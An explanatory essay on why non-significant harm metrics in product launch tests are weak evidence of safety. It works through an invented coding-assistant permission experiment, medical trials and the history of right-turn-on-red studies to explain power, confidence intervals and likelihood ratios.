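# Reading non-significant harm metrics as evidence of safety in product launch decisions

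## What is a launch test, and what does "not significant" mean in one?

Before a large software company releases a change to all its users, it usually tries the change on some of them. The standard method is an online controlled experiment, or A/B test. A program randomly assigns users to a control group, which keeps the existing product, or a treatment group, which gets the same product with one change. The company records what people in both groups do, typically for a week or two, and compares the results. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a catalogue of misread experiments at Microsoft, points out that seasons, other launches and competitors' moves affect both groups equally, so they don't explain a difference between the groups. The groups can still differ by chance, because random assignment removes only the systematic differences between the people in them. Most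 of the statistics in launch testing exists to deal with these chance differences.

Each test costs little once a company has built the system to run it. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run more than 20,000 experiments a year, many with over a million users each. The paper also explains that firms run these tests because about two thirds of the promising ideas these companies tested failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve.

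A metric is a number that the company computes from its records of the two groups. A success metric measures what the team hopes to improve. A guardrail metric measures something that the change must not make worse, or not by more than a stated amount. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives the example of a Spotify team that wants people to play more minutes of music. The team also checks that listeners are not giving up podcasts to do so, and that the app does not crash for more of them. On a website, the usual guardrail is page loading time. Almost any new feature increases it slightly, and Dmitriev and colleagues accept small increases but reject large ones. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of experiments after a guardrail detects a regression, although the same page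 indicates that this figure also includes experiments whose success metric merely failed to improve.

A test ends with the launch decision, which is whether to release ("ship") the change to everyone, withhold it, or keep testing. Schultzberg and colleagues say the reasoning behind this decision is rarely transparent and often varies from team to team. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) gives a short written rule. At least one success metric must improve significantly, and the results for every guardrail must show that any worsening is smaller than a stated margin or, if no margin was stated, that the metric has not deteriorated.

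Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes the decision as easy when success and guardrail metrics move the same way, and as a trade-off when the success metric improves and a guardrail gets worse. It also accepts a flat success metric as a clear result if the test was large enough to detect a movement. The guardrail visibly moves in all its examples. A guardrail that does not seem to move is harder to interpret, and this result is common when the harm is rare.

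### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, an AI program that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. The assistant currently asks for permission before running each command. The company would like it to run commands without asking, because the questions slow people down and most users click "yes" anyway.

The company and its numbers are invented, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a similar change to that firm's coding assistant. It reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, which suggests that approving them had become a habit.

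The invented company's guardrail metric is the share of users who lose work within two weeks to an unwanted action, such as a deleted folder or an overwritten file. The company puts 10,000 users in each group.

| | Control (asks first) | Treatment (runs unasked) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who lost work within two weeks | 20 | 28 |
| Share | 0.20% | 0.28% |

Eight more people lost work in the treatment group than in the control group, a difference of 0.08 percentage points. The team has to decide how to interpret this result.

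### The statistical terms

A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that the data may contradict. The simplest check on a guardrail metric is an inferiority test, which flags the metric only if the data show that it has become worse. Its null hypothesis is "no harm", which in this example means that running commands unasked does not raise the rate of lost work.

The *standard error* is the typical amount by which chance alone would shift the measured difference if the company could repeat the whole test many times. For two shares it depends on the shares themselves and on the sizes of the groups:

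√(0.0020 × 0.9980 / 10,000 + 0.0028 × 0.9972 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00069

That is about 0.069 percentage points, so the observed difference lies roughly 1.16 standard errors above zero.

The *p-value* converts this distance into a probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. In the example, it is about 0.25 on a two-sided test, which counts deviations in either direction. An inferiority test counts only deviations for the worse and gives half that, about 0.12.

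Neither number is the probability that the change is harmless or that chance produced the extra eight losses. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that chance is acting alone, so it cannot also measure how likely that assumption is. Spotify's *What is an Inferiority Test?*, a mostly careful page, makes the latter mistake when it explains a flagged regression as one with less than a 5% probability of having occurred by chance. That misreading is second on Greenland and colleagues' list of twenty-five.

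The *significance level* is the cut-off for the p-value, which the team sets before the test, nearly always at 0.05. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is at or below the cut-off, and "not significant" otherwise. With 20 losses in the control group, the treatment group would have needed at least 35 for the two-sided test to give a significant result.

A test with such a cut-off can make two kinds of error. On an inferiority test, a *false positive* is an alarm about a harmless change, and a *false negative* is a real harm that raises no alarm. (The labels are swapped on a non-inferiority test, which starts from the opposite null hypothesis.) The significance level sets the false positive rate. Kohavi and colleagues describe a way to check this rate, the A/A test, in which both groups get the same product. With a cut-off of 0.05, about 5% of these comparisons should be significant,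 and a different rate means something is wrong with the statistics.

The rate of false negatives, which is not fixed in the same way, depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size is real. A test with 80% power to detect a doubling of lost work would miss one doubling in five. Power rises with the number of users, but detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many. For both success and guardrail metrics, Dmitriev and colleagues advise at least 80% power to detect the smallest change that would matter to the business. Many tests fall short of this, even at experienced firms with software to help calculate power, according to *Rewarding Noise* (2026).

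Finally, the *95% confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that a significance test would not reject at the 0.05 level. Here it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.06 to +0.22 percentage points. If all the assumptions hold, intervals computed this way contain the true effect in 95% of tests, but Greenland and colleagues warn against concluding that any single interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

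### Two readings of one result

Two members of the team read the same table. One looks at the p-value of 0.25 and writes in the launch document, "No significant increase in lost work, so the change is safe." The other looks at the interval and writes, "Lost work may have more than doubled, or fallen slightly."

The second sentence accurately describes the interval. The control group's rate was 0.20%, so the interval corresponds to a rate between about 0.14% and about 0.42% with the change. For every million users, that is anything from 600 fewer people losing work in two weeks to 2,200 more.

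The first half of the first sentence is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A p-value above 0.05 means that the data would not be unusual if the change did no harm. Greenland and colleagues point out that the same data would also not be unusual under many other hypotheses. "Not significant" therefore means only that zero is one of the values compatible with the data. In the example, the value that fits the data best is the estimate itself, an increase of 0.08 percentage points, which would raise the rate of lost work by two fifths from 0.20%. A true increase of 0.16 points, to 0.36%, fits the data exactly as well as no increase, because the estimate lies halfway between the two.

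The label also depends heavily on how many users the company enrolled. With 40,000 people in each group and the same two rates, the counts would be 80 and 112, the standard error would halve, and the p-value would drop to about 0.02. The launch document would then report a significant harm, even though the assistant was no more dangerous. Greenland and colleagues make the point with two imaginary medical trials in which the observed difference is exactly 3. One has a standard error of 2 and a p-value of 0.13, and the other has a standard error of 1 and a p-value of 0.003. A reader who sorted the trials by significance would wrongly think that they disagreed.

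The error is to take the absence of a significant worsening as evidence that there is no worsening, or none that matters, without asking whether the test could have detected one. Dmitriev and colleagues report an example from the news site MSN.com, where page views per user rose by 0.5% in one experiment and the rise was not significant. A change of 0.5% is often meaningful for a site of that size. The team could not treat the effect as zero, because the confidence interval ran to about 5% on either side and the test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more. An effect several times larger than the one the business cared about could have gone unnoticed. The same reasoning applies to harms, even though page views are something a company wants to raise.

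*The Cult of Stat Sig* (Martini, 2024), an essay by an economist at a company that sells experimentation software, gives a starker example, in which the interval for a change's effect on user retention runs from −18% to +2%. By the usual convention this result is "not significant", and many dashboards would show it in the same grey as a tight interval around zero.

Some companies have built the error into their procedures. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, discusses neutral launches, which are changes such as software migrations that should not affect users' experience. It says that most experimentation platforms pass such a change as safe whenever the confidence interval contains zero. The paper offers no survey to support "most", but its objection to the rule holds regardless. A small test has a large standard error and therefore a wide interval,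 which nearly always contains zero, so a change passes more easily when the team collects less data. If the coding-assistant company had enrolled 1,000 users per group instead of 10,000, a true doubling of lost work would have meant about four people losing work instead of two, and the rule would usually have passed the change.

The opposite error is to treat every harm that the test failed to rule out as real, and people who have just learned about the first error are prone to it. In the example, this would mean claiming that the new assistant destroys work 40% more often than the old one. The estimate is a 40% increase, but the interval includes a decrease, and chance could easily produce eight extra cases among 20,000 people. A harmless change will show more losses in the treatment group in close to half of all tests. A company that held back every change with an unfavourable-looking guardrail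 would therefore stop about half of its harmless changes if it used one guardrail, and about 97% if it used five unrelated ones.

In the example, if the company would refuse to launch a change that doubled the rate of lost work, its result is inconclusive, because it is compatible with both no harm and a harm the company would refuse. More users would narrow the interval but could never show that the harm is exactly zero. If the company required the interval to lie entirely below zero, a change with no effect would pass only one time in forty, however large the test. A workable standard for evidence of safety therefore has to include an amount of worsening that the company would accept, and a non-inferiority test requires the company to set that amount in advance.

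## How much evidence of safety does a non-significant harm result give?

The classic warning against reading "not significant" as "no difference" comes from a medical paper, Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). The paper discusses a trial that compared two emergency treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, in which a doctor injects a chemical that closes the veins. A calculation in the trial report suggested that the researchers needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. The trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments truly differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. The result was not significant, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

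Sung, Yung and colleagues (1993), in *Octreotide infusion or emergency sclerotherapy for variceal haemorrhage*, report that sclerotherapy initially controlled bleeding in 90% of patients and octreotide in 84% (p = 0.55). They give the 95% confidence interval for the difference as 0 to 19.5 percentage points, but with a p-value that large the interval must extend well below zero. If each group had 50 patients, the usual formula gives about −7 to +19. Octreotide might therefore have controlled bleeding in anywhere from 19 fewer patients per hundred than sclerotherapy to 7 more. Hospital mortality was 27% in one group and 20% in the other, a difference they also report as not significant. Jenkins, Shields and colleagues, in *A multicentre randomised trial comparing octreotide and injection sclerotherapy*, later compared the same treatments in 150 patients and still described octreotide's value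 as undetermined.

A non-significant result is good evidence that a harm is absent if the test would almost certainly have detected the harm. The strength of this evidence depends on the test's power. The title of Altman and Bland's note, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", therefore goes too far if taken literally. But they give good advice to anyone who hears that there is "no evidence" of a harm, which is to ask first whether there are any data at all.

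### What the words "not significant" are worth

The calculation compares two hypotheses, no harm and a harm of some stated size. If the change does no harm, the result is "not significant" with probability 1 − α, where α is the significance level. If the harm is real, the same result occurs whenever the test misses it, which has probability 1 − power. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable the result is without the harm than with it:

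likelihood ratio = (1 − α) / (1 − power)

A ratio of 1 means that the result favors neither hypothesis. The octreotide trial had a 5% significance level and 5% power, so its ratio was 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the slogan was exactly right for that trial.

In the coding-assistant example (20 of 10,000 control users and 28 of 10,000 treatment users lost work), a one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the estimated increase is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the change truly raises the rate of lost work by 0.10 percentage points, from 0.20% to 0.30%, the standard error is about 0.071 points. The increase is then about 1.42 standard errors, and the estimate passes the cut-off in about 41% of tests. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

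| True rise in the rate of lost work | Power | Likelihood ratio of "not significant" (no harm against this rise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points, to 0.25% | 18% | 1.2 |
| 0.10 points, to 0.30% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 0.20 points, to 0.40% (a doubling) | 83% | 5.5 |
| 0.30 points, to 0.50% | 97% | 37 |

A ratio of 1.6 is very weak evidence of safety. If no harm and a 0.10-point rise were the only possibilities and equally probable at the start, the non-significant result would raise the probability of no harm from 50% to 62%. With 40,000 users in each group, the power against that rise would be 88% and the ratio about 8. But no test gives a high ratio against every harm, because as the harm gets smaller, the power falls towards 5% and the ratio towards 1.

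A significant result from the same test would be much stronger evidence. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust significant results, and the corresponding ratio there is power divided by significance level. For the 0.10-point rise, that is 0.41 / 0.05, or about 8 to 1 in favour of harm.

### What the label leaves out

With 20 losses in the control group, the one-sided test is not significant whenever the treatment group has 31 or fewer losses. The ratio of 1.6 treats all those outcomes as the same result. A company that has the actual counts has no reason to do this, since it can calculate how probable the observed estimate was under each hypothesis.

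On a normal approximation, which treats chance differences as following a bell curve, the answer depends on how far the estimate lies from each hypothesis. The estimate of 0.08 points is 1.16 standard errors above zero but only 0.29 standard errors below 0.10. The likelihood ratio is therefore

exp((1.16² − 0.29²) / 2) ≈ 1.9

in favour of the 0.10-point rise. So the counts are weak evidence of harm, and the label turns them into weak evidence of safety. The next table repeats the calculation for other outcomes.

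| Losses in treatment group (control: 20) | Label | No harm or a 0.10-point rise? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | not significant | 3.5 to 1 for no harm |
| 24 | not significant | 1.3 to 1 for no harm |
| 28 | not significant | 1.9 to 1 for the rise |
| 31 | not significant | 3.3 to 1 for the rise |
| 32 | significant | 3.9 to 1 for the rise |

Between the last two rows one more person loses work. The label flips, and the evidence barely changes.

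The label also overstates the evidence against a doubling. We would expect the 48 people who lost work to split 24 and 24 if the change did no harm, and 16 and 32 if it doubled the risk. The observed split of 20 and 28 is exactly halfway between these. A likelihood calculation on the ratio of the two rates favors no harm by only 1.1 to 1. Treating the doubling as a fixed rise of 0.20 points gives 2.3 to 1, which is still less than half the 5.5 to 1 that the label alone would suggest.

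### Calculating power after the test

A team worried about low power may try to check it from the results. It calculates the chance that the test would have been significant if the true effect equaled the observed one. Statisticians call this number *observed power*. Its advocates reason that if observed power was high and the result was still not significant, the effect is probably absent.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that observed power is only the p-value in another form. For a one-sided test on normally distributed data,

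observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

where z is the estimate in standard errors and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The only input from the data is z, which also fixes the p-value. At a p-value of exactly 0.05, observed power is 50%, and at any higher p-value it is lower. The combination that the argument needs, a non-significant result with high observed power, therefore never occurs in this test. (Two-sided tests can go slightly above 50%, and tests with skewed distributions can go further.)

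Worse, observed power rises as the evidence of harm gets stronger. In the coding-assistant test, 24 losses in the treatment group would give an observed power of 15%, the actual 28 losses give 31%, and 31 losses would give 46%. A team that trusted a null result more when observed power was higher would feel safest with 31 losses, where the evidence of harm is strongest. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

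Some A/B tests are still reported with observed power, which is calculated from the effect the test found. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors to one web page took the desired action, against 3 of 82 on another. The article that reported the test described its observed power of 97% as well beyond the accepted minimum. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer put the power before the experiment at about 3%. In slides for a talk on the paper, Kohavi (2022) tells the builders of testing software not to show observed power. Zhang (2025), in *Real power saves you but post-hoc power tricks you*, an article from the testing vendor Optimizely, agrees that it adds no value. Zhang also claims that non-significant results "mean nothing" without a power analysis, which is too strong, because a confidence interval has the same width whether or not anyone planned the sample size.

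According to Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), critics often explain this objection badly, and power calculated after a study is not automatically invalid. That is correct, but the calculation is flawed when it uses the study's own estimate of the effect. Power to detect a harm whose size the company chose independently of the study's result, such as the 0.10-point rise above, is the same before and after the test.

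The person calculating power still has a lot of freedom. Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, describes a lawsuit over whether the epilepsy drug gabapentin increased suicidality, in which he was an expert for the plaintiffs. The defence's statistician calculated that pooled trials with 4,932 patients had 80% power to detect a risk 3.18 times as high on the drug. The calculation assumed a base rate of 0.22%, which came from trials of every drug in the class. In the gabapentin trials, only one of 2,029 placebo patients was a case, or about 0.05%. The figure of 3.18 had no medical basis and was just the relative risk at which power reached 80%. Power to detect a doubling of risk was under 25% with the statistician's base rate and under 10% with the lower one. The trials recorded three cases in total, too few to show that the drug was safe,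 and an approximate 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.15 to 8.8.

High power can mislead even when nobody has manipulated the calculation. Greenland describes a hypothetical trial with no flaws and 1,000 patients in each group, in which 48 patients on the new treatment and 32 on placebo have an adverse event. The p-value is 0.07, and the power to detect a doubling of risk is over 85%. The formula that uses only the label "not significant" would favor no harm over a doubling of risk by more than 6 to 1. Yet the observed relative risk is 1.5, and the data are about 2.3 times as probable if the treatment doubles the risk as they are if it has no effect.

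Error Statistics' *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016), a blog post in reply, defends a narrower use of power. It cites a 1988 textbook in which the psychologist Jacob Cohen inferred from high power and a null result only that the effect was no larger than the one the test had high power to detect, not that it was zero. Both positions hold in Greenland's example. A one-sided test of "the risk at least doubled" has a p-value of 0.10, so anyone who accepts a 10% error rate can claim that the risk less than doubled. A doubling still fits the data better than no harm does, because the best-fitting value lies between them.

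An upper limit on the harm is more useful for a launch decision. But power is a crude way to get one, as acknowledged in the blog post, because the calculation treats a result just short of the significance cut-off the same as one far from it.

### Why the confidence interval is the better report

The interval gives that upper limit directly from the observed estimate. In the coding-assistant test, it runs from −0.06 to +0.22 points, which readers can compare with the size of harm that worries them.

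Hoenig and Heisey argue that power adds no useful information once the confidence interval has been calculated. In their example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 falls just short of significance on a two-sided test. The power to detect a true effect of 4 was 97%, so someone reasoning from power would dismiss an effect that large. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, which includes 4.

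Values just inside and just outside an interval fit the data almost equally well, and values in the middle fit much better. A weakness of intervals is that people treat the ends as sharp cutoffs. Greenland and colleagues suggest also giving a p-value for each effect size that matters. For the coding assistant, the two-sided p-values are 0.25 for no harm, 0.77 for a rise of 0.10 points and 0.08 for a rise of 0.20 points. Including all three in a launch document would make it hard to summarise the result as "no significant increase, so safe".

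Another advantage of intervals is that analysts can combine them across several tests. They cannot do this with verdicts of "not significant", and counting those verdicts is dangerous. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five were significant, but together they showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value because most of the individual trials were not significant. Greenland and colleagues give a smaller example in which five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10, combine to give a p-value of 0.01. If a company tests the same risky feature in five products and gets a small, non-significant increase in harm each time, the combined results may be evidence of harm rather than five separate signs of safety.

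### When a null result does support safety

A non-significant result supports safety when the whole confidence interval lies below the smallest harm that would matter. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Power Analysis is Essential*, though it uses a success metric. An earlier study of 919 website visits had found that rounding the corners of buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%. They repeated the comparison in three tests with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. The estimated increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. The upper limits of the intervals, calculated from the p-values, are roughly 0.4%, 1.4% and 1.6%. These limits rule out the 55% increase and any increase above 2%, the smallest effect they had first set out to detect. They later lowered that target to 0.5%, and two of the three intervals include an effect of that size.

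Harm metrics rarely allow such precision, because the events are rare. The same paper gives a rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group for 80% power:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the change to detect and σ² is the variance of the metric, which for a rate p is p(1 − p). Clicks are common, so a few hundred thousand users are often enough. To detect a 10% relative increase in a 0.20% rate of lost work, the company would need about 800,000 users in each group. It would need about 8 million in each group to detect the same relative increase in a harm ten times rarer.

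Hoenig and Heisey point out a problem with requiring 80% power against the largest acceptable harm and then passing only changes with non-significant results: a very precise test can cause a safe change to be rejected. Suppose the company would accept a rise of up to 0.10 points and tests a million users in each group. An estimated rise of 0.015 points would have a confidence interval from about 0.002 to 0.028. This is excellent evidence that the harm is acceptably small, but the company would reject the change because the result is significant. A non-significant result is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a finding of safety.

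All of this assumes that the metric records the harm. Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value can come from a fault in how a study was run as easily as from the absence of an effect. If the assistant's logs missed half of all lost work in both groups, the counts would be 10 and 14 instead of 20 and 28. The upper end of the interval would then fall from +0.22 to +0.14 points, and the change would look safer because the logs were incomplete.

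### A third verdict

The coding-assistant result is inconclusive. Lakens (2017) points out that with such a result, there may still be an effect large enough to matter. A report that classifies results only as "harmful" or "safe" has no category for inconclusive ones.

*Three-Decision Methods* (Rice and Krakauer, 2023) reviews a proposal from the 1950s that the statistician John Tukey later called a "sensible formulation" of significance tests. The analyst concludes that the true effect is above a chosen value, concludes that it is below that value, or makes no decision. If a conclusion in the wrong direction carries a loss of 1, making no decision carries a loss of α/2, which is one fortieth at the usual 5% level. The analyst then minimizes expected loss by committing to a direction only when the probability of being wrong is below one in forty.

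By this accounting, a standard test at the 5% level with less than 12% power does worse on average than ignoring the data and making no decision, because too many of its few significant results are in the wrong direction. The octreotide trial, with 5% power, was below that threshold.

The chosen value doesn't have to be zero. If the coding-assistant company sets it at a rise of 0.10 points, "above" means too harmful to launch and "below" means acceptable. The interval from −0.06 to +0.22 contains 0.10, so the result is "no decision". Weighting errors in both directions equally is less suitable here, since launching a harmful change and withholding a harmless one are seldom equally bad.

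Rice and Krakauer acknowledge that some critics find the approach impractical, and a launch decision shows why. The company can keep testing, but until it has an answer, the assistant must either ask for permission or not. "No decision" accurately describes the evidence, but the company still needs a rule for which version users get in the meantime.

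## How common is the mistake, and what happened with right turns on red?

One count from academic journals gives a rough idea of how common the mistake is. *The Importance of Beta, the Type II Error and Sample Size* (Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues, 1978) re-examined 71 randomized medical trials reported as "negative". Of these, 50 had more than a 10% chance of missing a true improvement of 50%, and 67 had more than a 10% chance of missing one of 25%. Most of the trials were therefore too small for a null result to be strong evidence of no benefit, although the count doesn't show how many investigators drew the wrong conclusion from one.

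*Scientists Rise Up Against Statistical Significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) drew on earlier surveys of 791 articles in five journals and found that about half wrongly took non-significance to mean no effect. For A/B tests, the closest thing to a count is an unsupported claim by Alcain and colleagues about "most" experimentation platforms.

*Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways* (Harshman, 2004), a set of slides for a transport research meeting, gives a typical example. A psychology article on memory for words had found no significant difference in women's advantage across three tests, and concluded that women were "equally advantaged" on all of them. Harshman was agreeing with Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher who had complained for two decades that traffic engineers make the same mistake about crashes. One of Hauer's cases is the American rule that lets drivers turn right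 at a red light. Like the coding assistant that runs commands without asking, these drivers can go ahead on their own judgment instead of waiting for a signal.

### Virginia's 20 intersections

From 1972, Virginia allowed a right turn on red only where a sign permitted it. By 1975, local engineers had put up signs at 839 of the 9,740 approaches where the turn was possible, or 8.6%. That February, the state legislature, which wanted to save fuel, asked for a study of whether to change the law. The main alternative was to allow the turn unless a sign forbade it, which would open about 80% of approaches.

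Parker, Jordan and colleagues had six months for *Right Turn on Red* (1976), which compared police crash reports from 20 intersections for the year before and the year after the signs went up.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes with injuries | 43 | 60 |
| People injured | 69 | 72 |
| Crashes with property damage only | 265 | 277 |
| All crashes | 308 | 337 |
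| Crashes per million trips through the intersections | 1.79 | 1.86 |

(Some retellings give 69 and 72 as the numbers of property-damage crashes. They are the numbers of people injured.)

Injury crashes rose by 40% and all crashes by 9%. The crash rates imply that traffic grew by about 5%, which explains part of both increases. Parker and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the rates of all crashes, injury crashes or property-damage crashes.

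If crashes vary only by chance, the 95% confidence interval for the traffic-adjusted change in injury crashes runs from about −10% to +96%. With 43 injury crashes in the first year, a two-sided test would have detected a true 30% rise only about a quarter of the time.

However, most of the extra injury crashes were more likely due to chance than to the new rule. The researchers read each crash report for signs of a turn on red. Ten crashes definitely involved one, and all ten caused only property damage. Five more possibly did, and two of those injured someone. The other 58 injury crashes in the second year showed no sign of a turn on red. Police reports can leave out a driver who causes a collision without being in it, but they would have had to leave out a great many such drivers to account for the rise. The number of people injured also barely changed.

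The ten to fifteen crashes linked to a turn on red made up 3% to 4% of the year's total, which is a more plausible size for the harm. If total crashes truly rose by 4%, a two-sided test on these numbers would have only about an 8% chance of detecting the rise. A non-significant result is therefore only 1.03 times as likely with no harm as with a 4% rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the researchers would have needed about 10,000 crashes in each period instead of about 300.

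Because crashes are rare, the uncertainty in a count of 43 depends almost entirely on the 43, even though the 20 intersections carried about 170 million trips in the first year. A commenter on a blog post about Hauer's *The harm done by tests of significance* (2004) is therefore wrong to suggest that such studies are more precise than they look because the true sample is all the cars that passed through without crashing. The same applies to a software company with millions of users and a few dozen cases of lost work.

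### From "no significant difference" to "no significant hazard"

The safety claim grew stronger between the study's findings and the covering letter to the governor and legislature. In their findings, Parker and colleagues reported no "statistically significant difference" in the frequency or severity of crashes. In their conclusions, they wrote that right turns on red saved time and energy "without compromising highway safety". In the covering letter, the state's highway commissioner and its director of highway safety wrote that they could discern "no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians" from the proposed rule.

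In the findings, "significant" describes a test result, but most readers of the letter would take it to mean "large enough to worry about". The letter did acknowledge that some crashes would follow, but said they were expected to be infrequent and minor.

The claim about pedestrians had even less evidence to support it. Parker and colleagues themselves called danger to pedestrians probably the most serious objection to the rule and perhaps the least documented. Their crash tables include three pedestrian crashes, none of which involved a turn on red.

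The intersections were also unusually favorable, because engineers had chosen places with few pedestrians, low speed limits and light right-turning traffic for the first signs. The researchers warned readers to apply the results only to similar places, but then recommended a rule that would allow the turn at about 80% of approaches, up from 8.6%. A software company does something similar if it tests an autonomous assistant on volunteers who keep careful backups and then releases it to everyone.

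They treated a non-significant rise in injury crashes as no rise, but read non-significant changes in a welcome direction as trends. At a separate group of approaches, they counted "conflicts", moments when a driver braked or changed lanes to avoid a collision. Conflicts fell from 171 to 148. The fall was not significant, but they presented this in the abstract as showing that the rule reduces the potential for crashes. They also saw slightly fewer rear-end crashes and more crashes at an angle. Neither change was significant, but they took the pattern as some support for the idea that turns on red change the type of crash without adding to the number.

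### Small studies tested one at a time

Virginia also relied on seven earlier studies. Parker and colleagues reviewed them and judged that only one met their two basic standards of design. But because six of the seven had found no significant harm, they argued that the studies were stronger evidence together than individually.

Hauer (1983) argues that knowledge about transport safety has to accumulate from small, noisy and varied studies, because large clean ones are rarely available. He objects to testing each study separately for significance, which throws most of that knowledge away, and calls the habit "a self-inflicted learning disability". Hauer (2004) compares it to "trying to sink a battleship by firing lead shot at it". Even a hundred small studies can't overturn the null hypothesis if each is tested against it separately, because no single one is strong enough.

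Hauer lists studies that compared the crashes counted under the new rule with the number expected without it. The table below shows four of them. The last column shows how many times more probable each result is if the rule raises crashes by 10% than if it has no effect.

| Study | Expected without the rule | Counted with the rule | Change | 10% rise against no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 24 | +26% | 1.21 |
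| B | 287 | 313 | +9% | 1.75 |
| C | 74 | 92 | +24% | 1.94 |
| D | 81 | 87 | +7% | 1.10 |
| Together | 461 | 516 | +12% | 4.5 |

All four studies found more crashes than expected. The p-value for the total depends on how certain the expected counts are. If they were known exactly, 516 crashes against 461 expected would give a p-value of about 0.01. But expected counts are estimates, usually based on crashes in an earlier period. If each estimate is based on about as many earlier crashes as the expected count itself, the p-values range from 0.16 to 0.64 for the individual studies and the p-value for the total is about 0.08. The 95% interval for the combined change is then about −1% to +27%.

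So even the total is not significant at the usual level. But the last column shows that the evidence still accumulates. Each study alone is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 1.9, but independent ratios multiply, and together they favor a 10% rise by 4.5 to 1. Hauer recommends this kind of calculation because the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis can be carried forward from one study to the next.

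The studies in Virginia's review had mixed results. At 79 intersections in Oklahoma, the crash rate fell by 4.7% after the change. Two studies in Indiana, covering 54 intersections in total, found more injury crashes but fewer crashes overall, and in one of them the overall decrease was close to significant. In Fort Lauderdale, total crashes rose by 21% at four intersections. The combined result therefore depends on which studies are included, and adding up only those that found increases will show an increase. The four studies justify a suspicion about crashes in general, and the proper next step was to look where a turn on red would do the most damage.

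### Where the harm appeared

A driver waiting to turn right on red looks left for a gap in traffic, so a pedestrian stepping off the curb on the driver's right is out of view. In *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (1981), Preusser, Leaf and colleagues looked for this kind of crash in New York State (excluding New York City, which prohibited the turn), Ohio, Wisconsin and New Orleans. All four had switched in the mid-1970s to allowing the turn unless a sign forbade it.

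Police computer records seldom showed whether the light was red, so the researchers counted every pedestrian or cyclist struck by a vehicle turning right at a traffic signal, on red or green. This total would have stayed the same if drivers had merely moved their turns, and their crashes, from green to red.

Crashes of this kind rose in every place studied. Between the twelve months before the change and the twelve months after it, pedestrian crashes rose from 284 to 436 across the four places, and cyclist crashes rose from 165 to 315 in the three states. The pedestrian increase is almost six standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. From longer monthly series, Preusser and colleagues estimated increases of 43% to 107% for pedestrians and 72% to 123% for cyclists.

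Some other change is unlikely to explain the jump in right-turn crashes, because the law took effect on three different dates depending on the place, and the jump came at about the local date each time. Crashes at signals involving other maneuvers, such as left turns, showed no comparable jump. The researchers also read more than 1,000 reports of crashes during turns on red. The victim had come from the driver's right in 67% of the pedestrian cases and 75% of the cyclist cases.

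These studies had far more data than Virginia's and a better metric. In New York State, vehicles turning right at signals struck an average of 114 pedestrians a year before the change and 163 after it. Over the same years, the average number of pedestrian crashes of all kinds fell slightly, from about 9,120 to 8,970. Chance alone moves a yearly total of that size by about 95 in either direction, so a rise of 49 would not stand out. An analyst who watched only the total would have seen no harm, even with the whole state's records.

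Preusser and colleagues summarize a study of 14 jurisdictions by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials that found the same pattern. Crashes at signals did not increase overall, but crashes with right-turning vehicles rose by 37%. For the coding assistant, the equivalent of all crashes at signals would be all lost work, including losses from crashed disks and users' own mistakes. The company would do better to count files that the assistant deleted or overwrote without permission, if it can identify them equally well in both groups.

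### A bad inference and a possibly good rule

This evidence doesn't settle whether states should have allowed right turns on red. The relative increases were large but from a small base. Crashes during turns on red made up only 1% to 3% of all pedestrian or cyclist crashes in the places studied, and few were fatal, probably because the cars were moving slowly. Preusser and colleagues explicitly declined to judge the rule's overall worth, which would also depend on crashes between vehicles and on the time and fuel saved.

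In Virginia, the average delayed right-turning driver waited 14 seconds less once right turns on red were legal. Parker and colleagues estimated that the general rule would save the state 3.1 million gallons of fuel a year. They valued the yearly savings at $1.7 million for fuel and $9.4 million for drivers' time, counted at the minimum wage.

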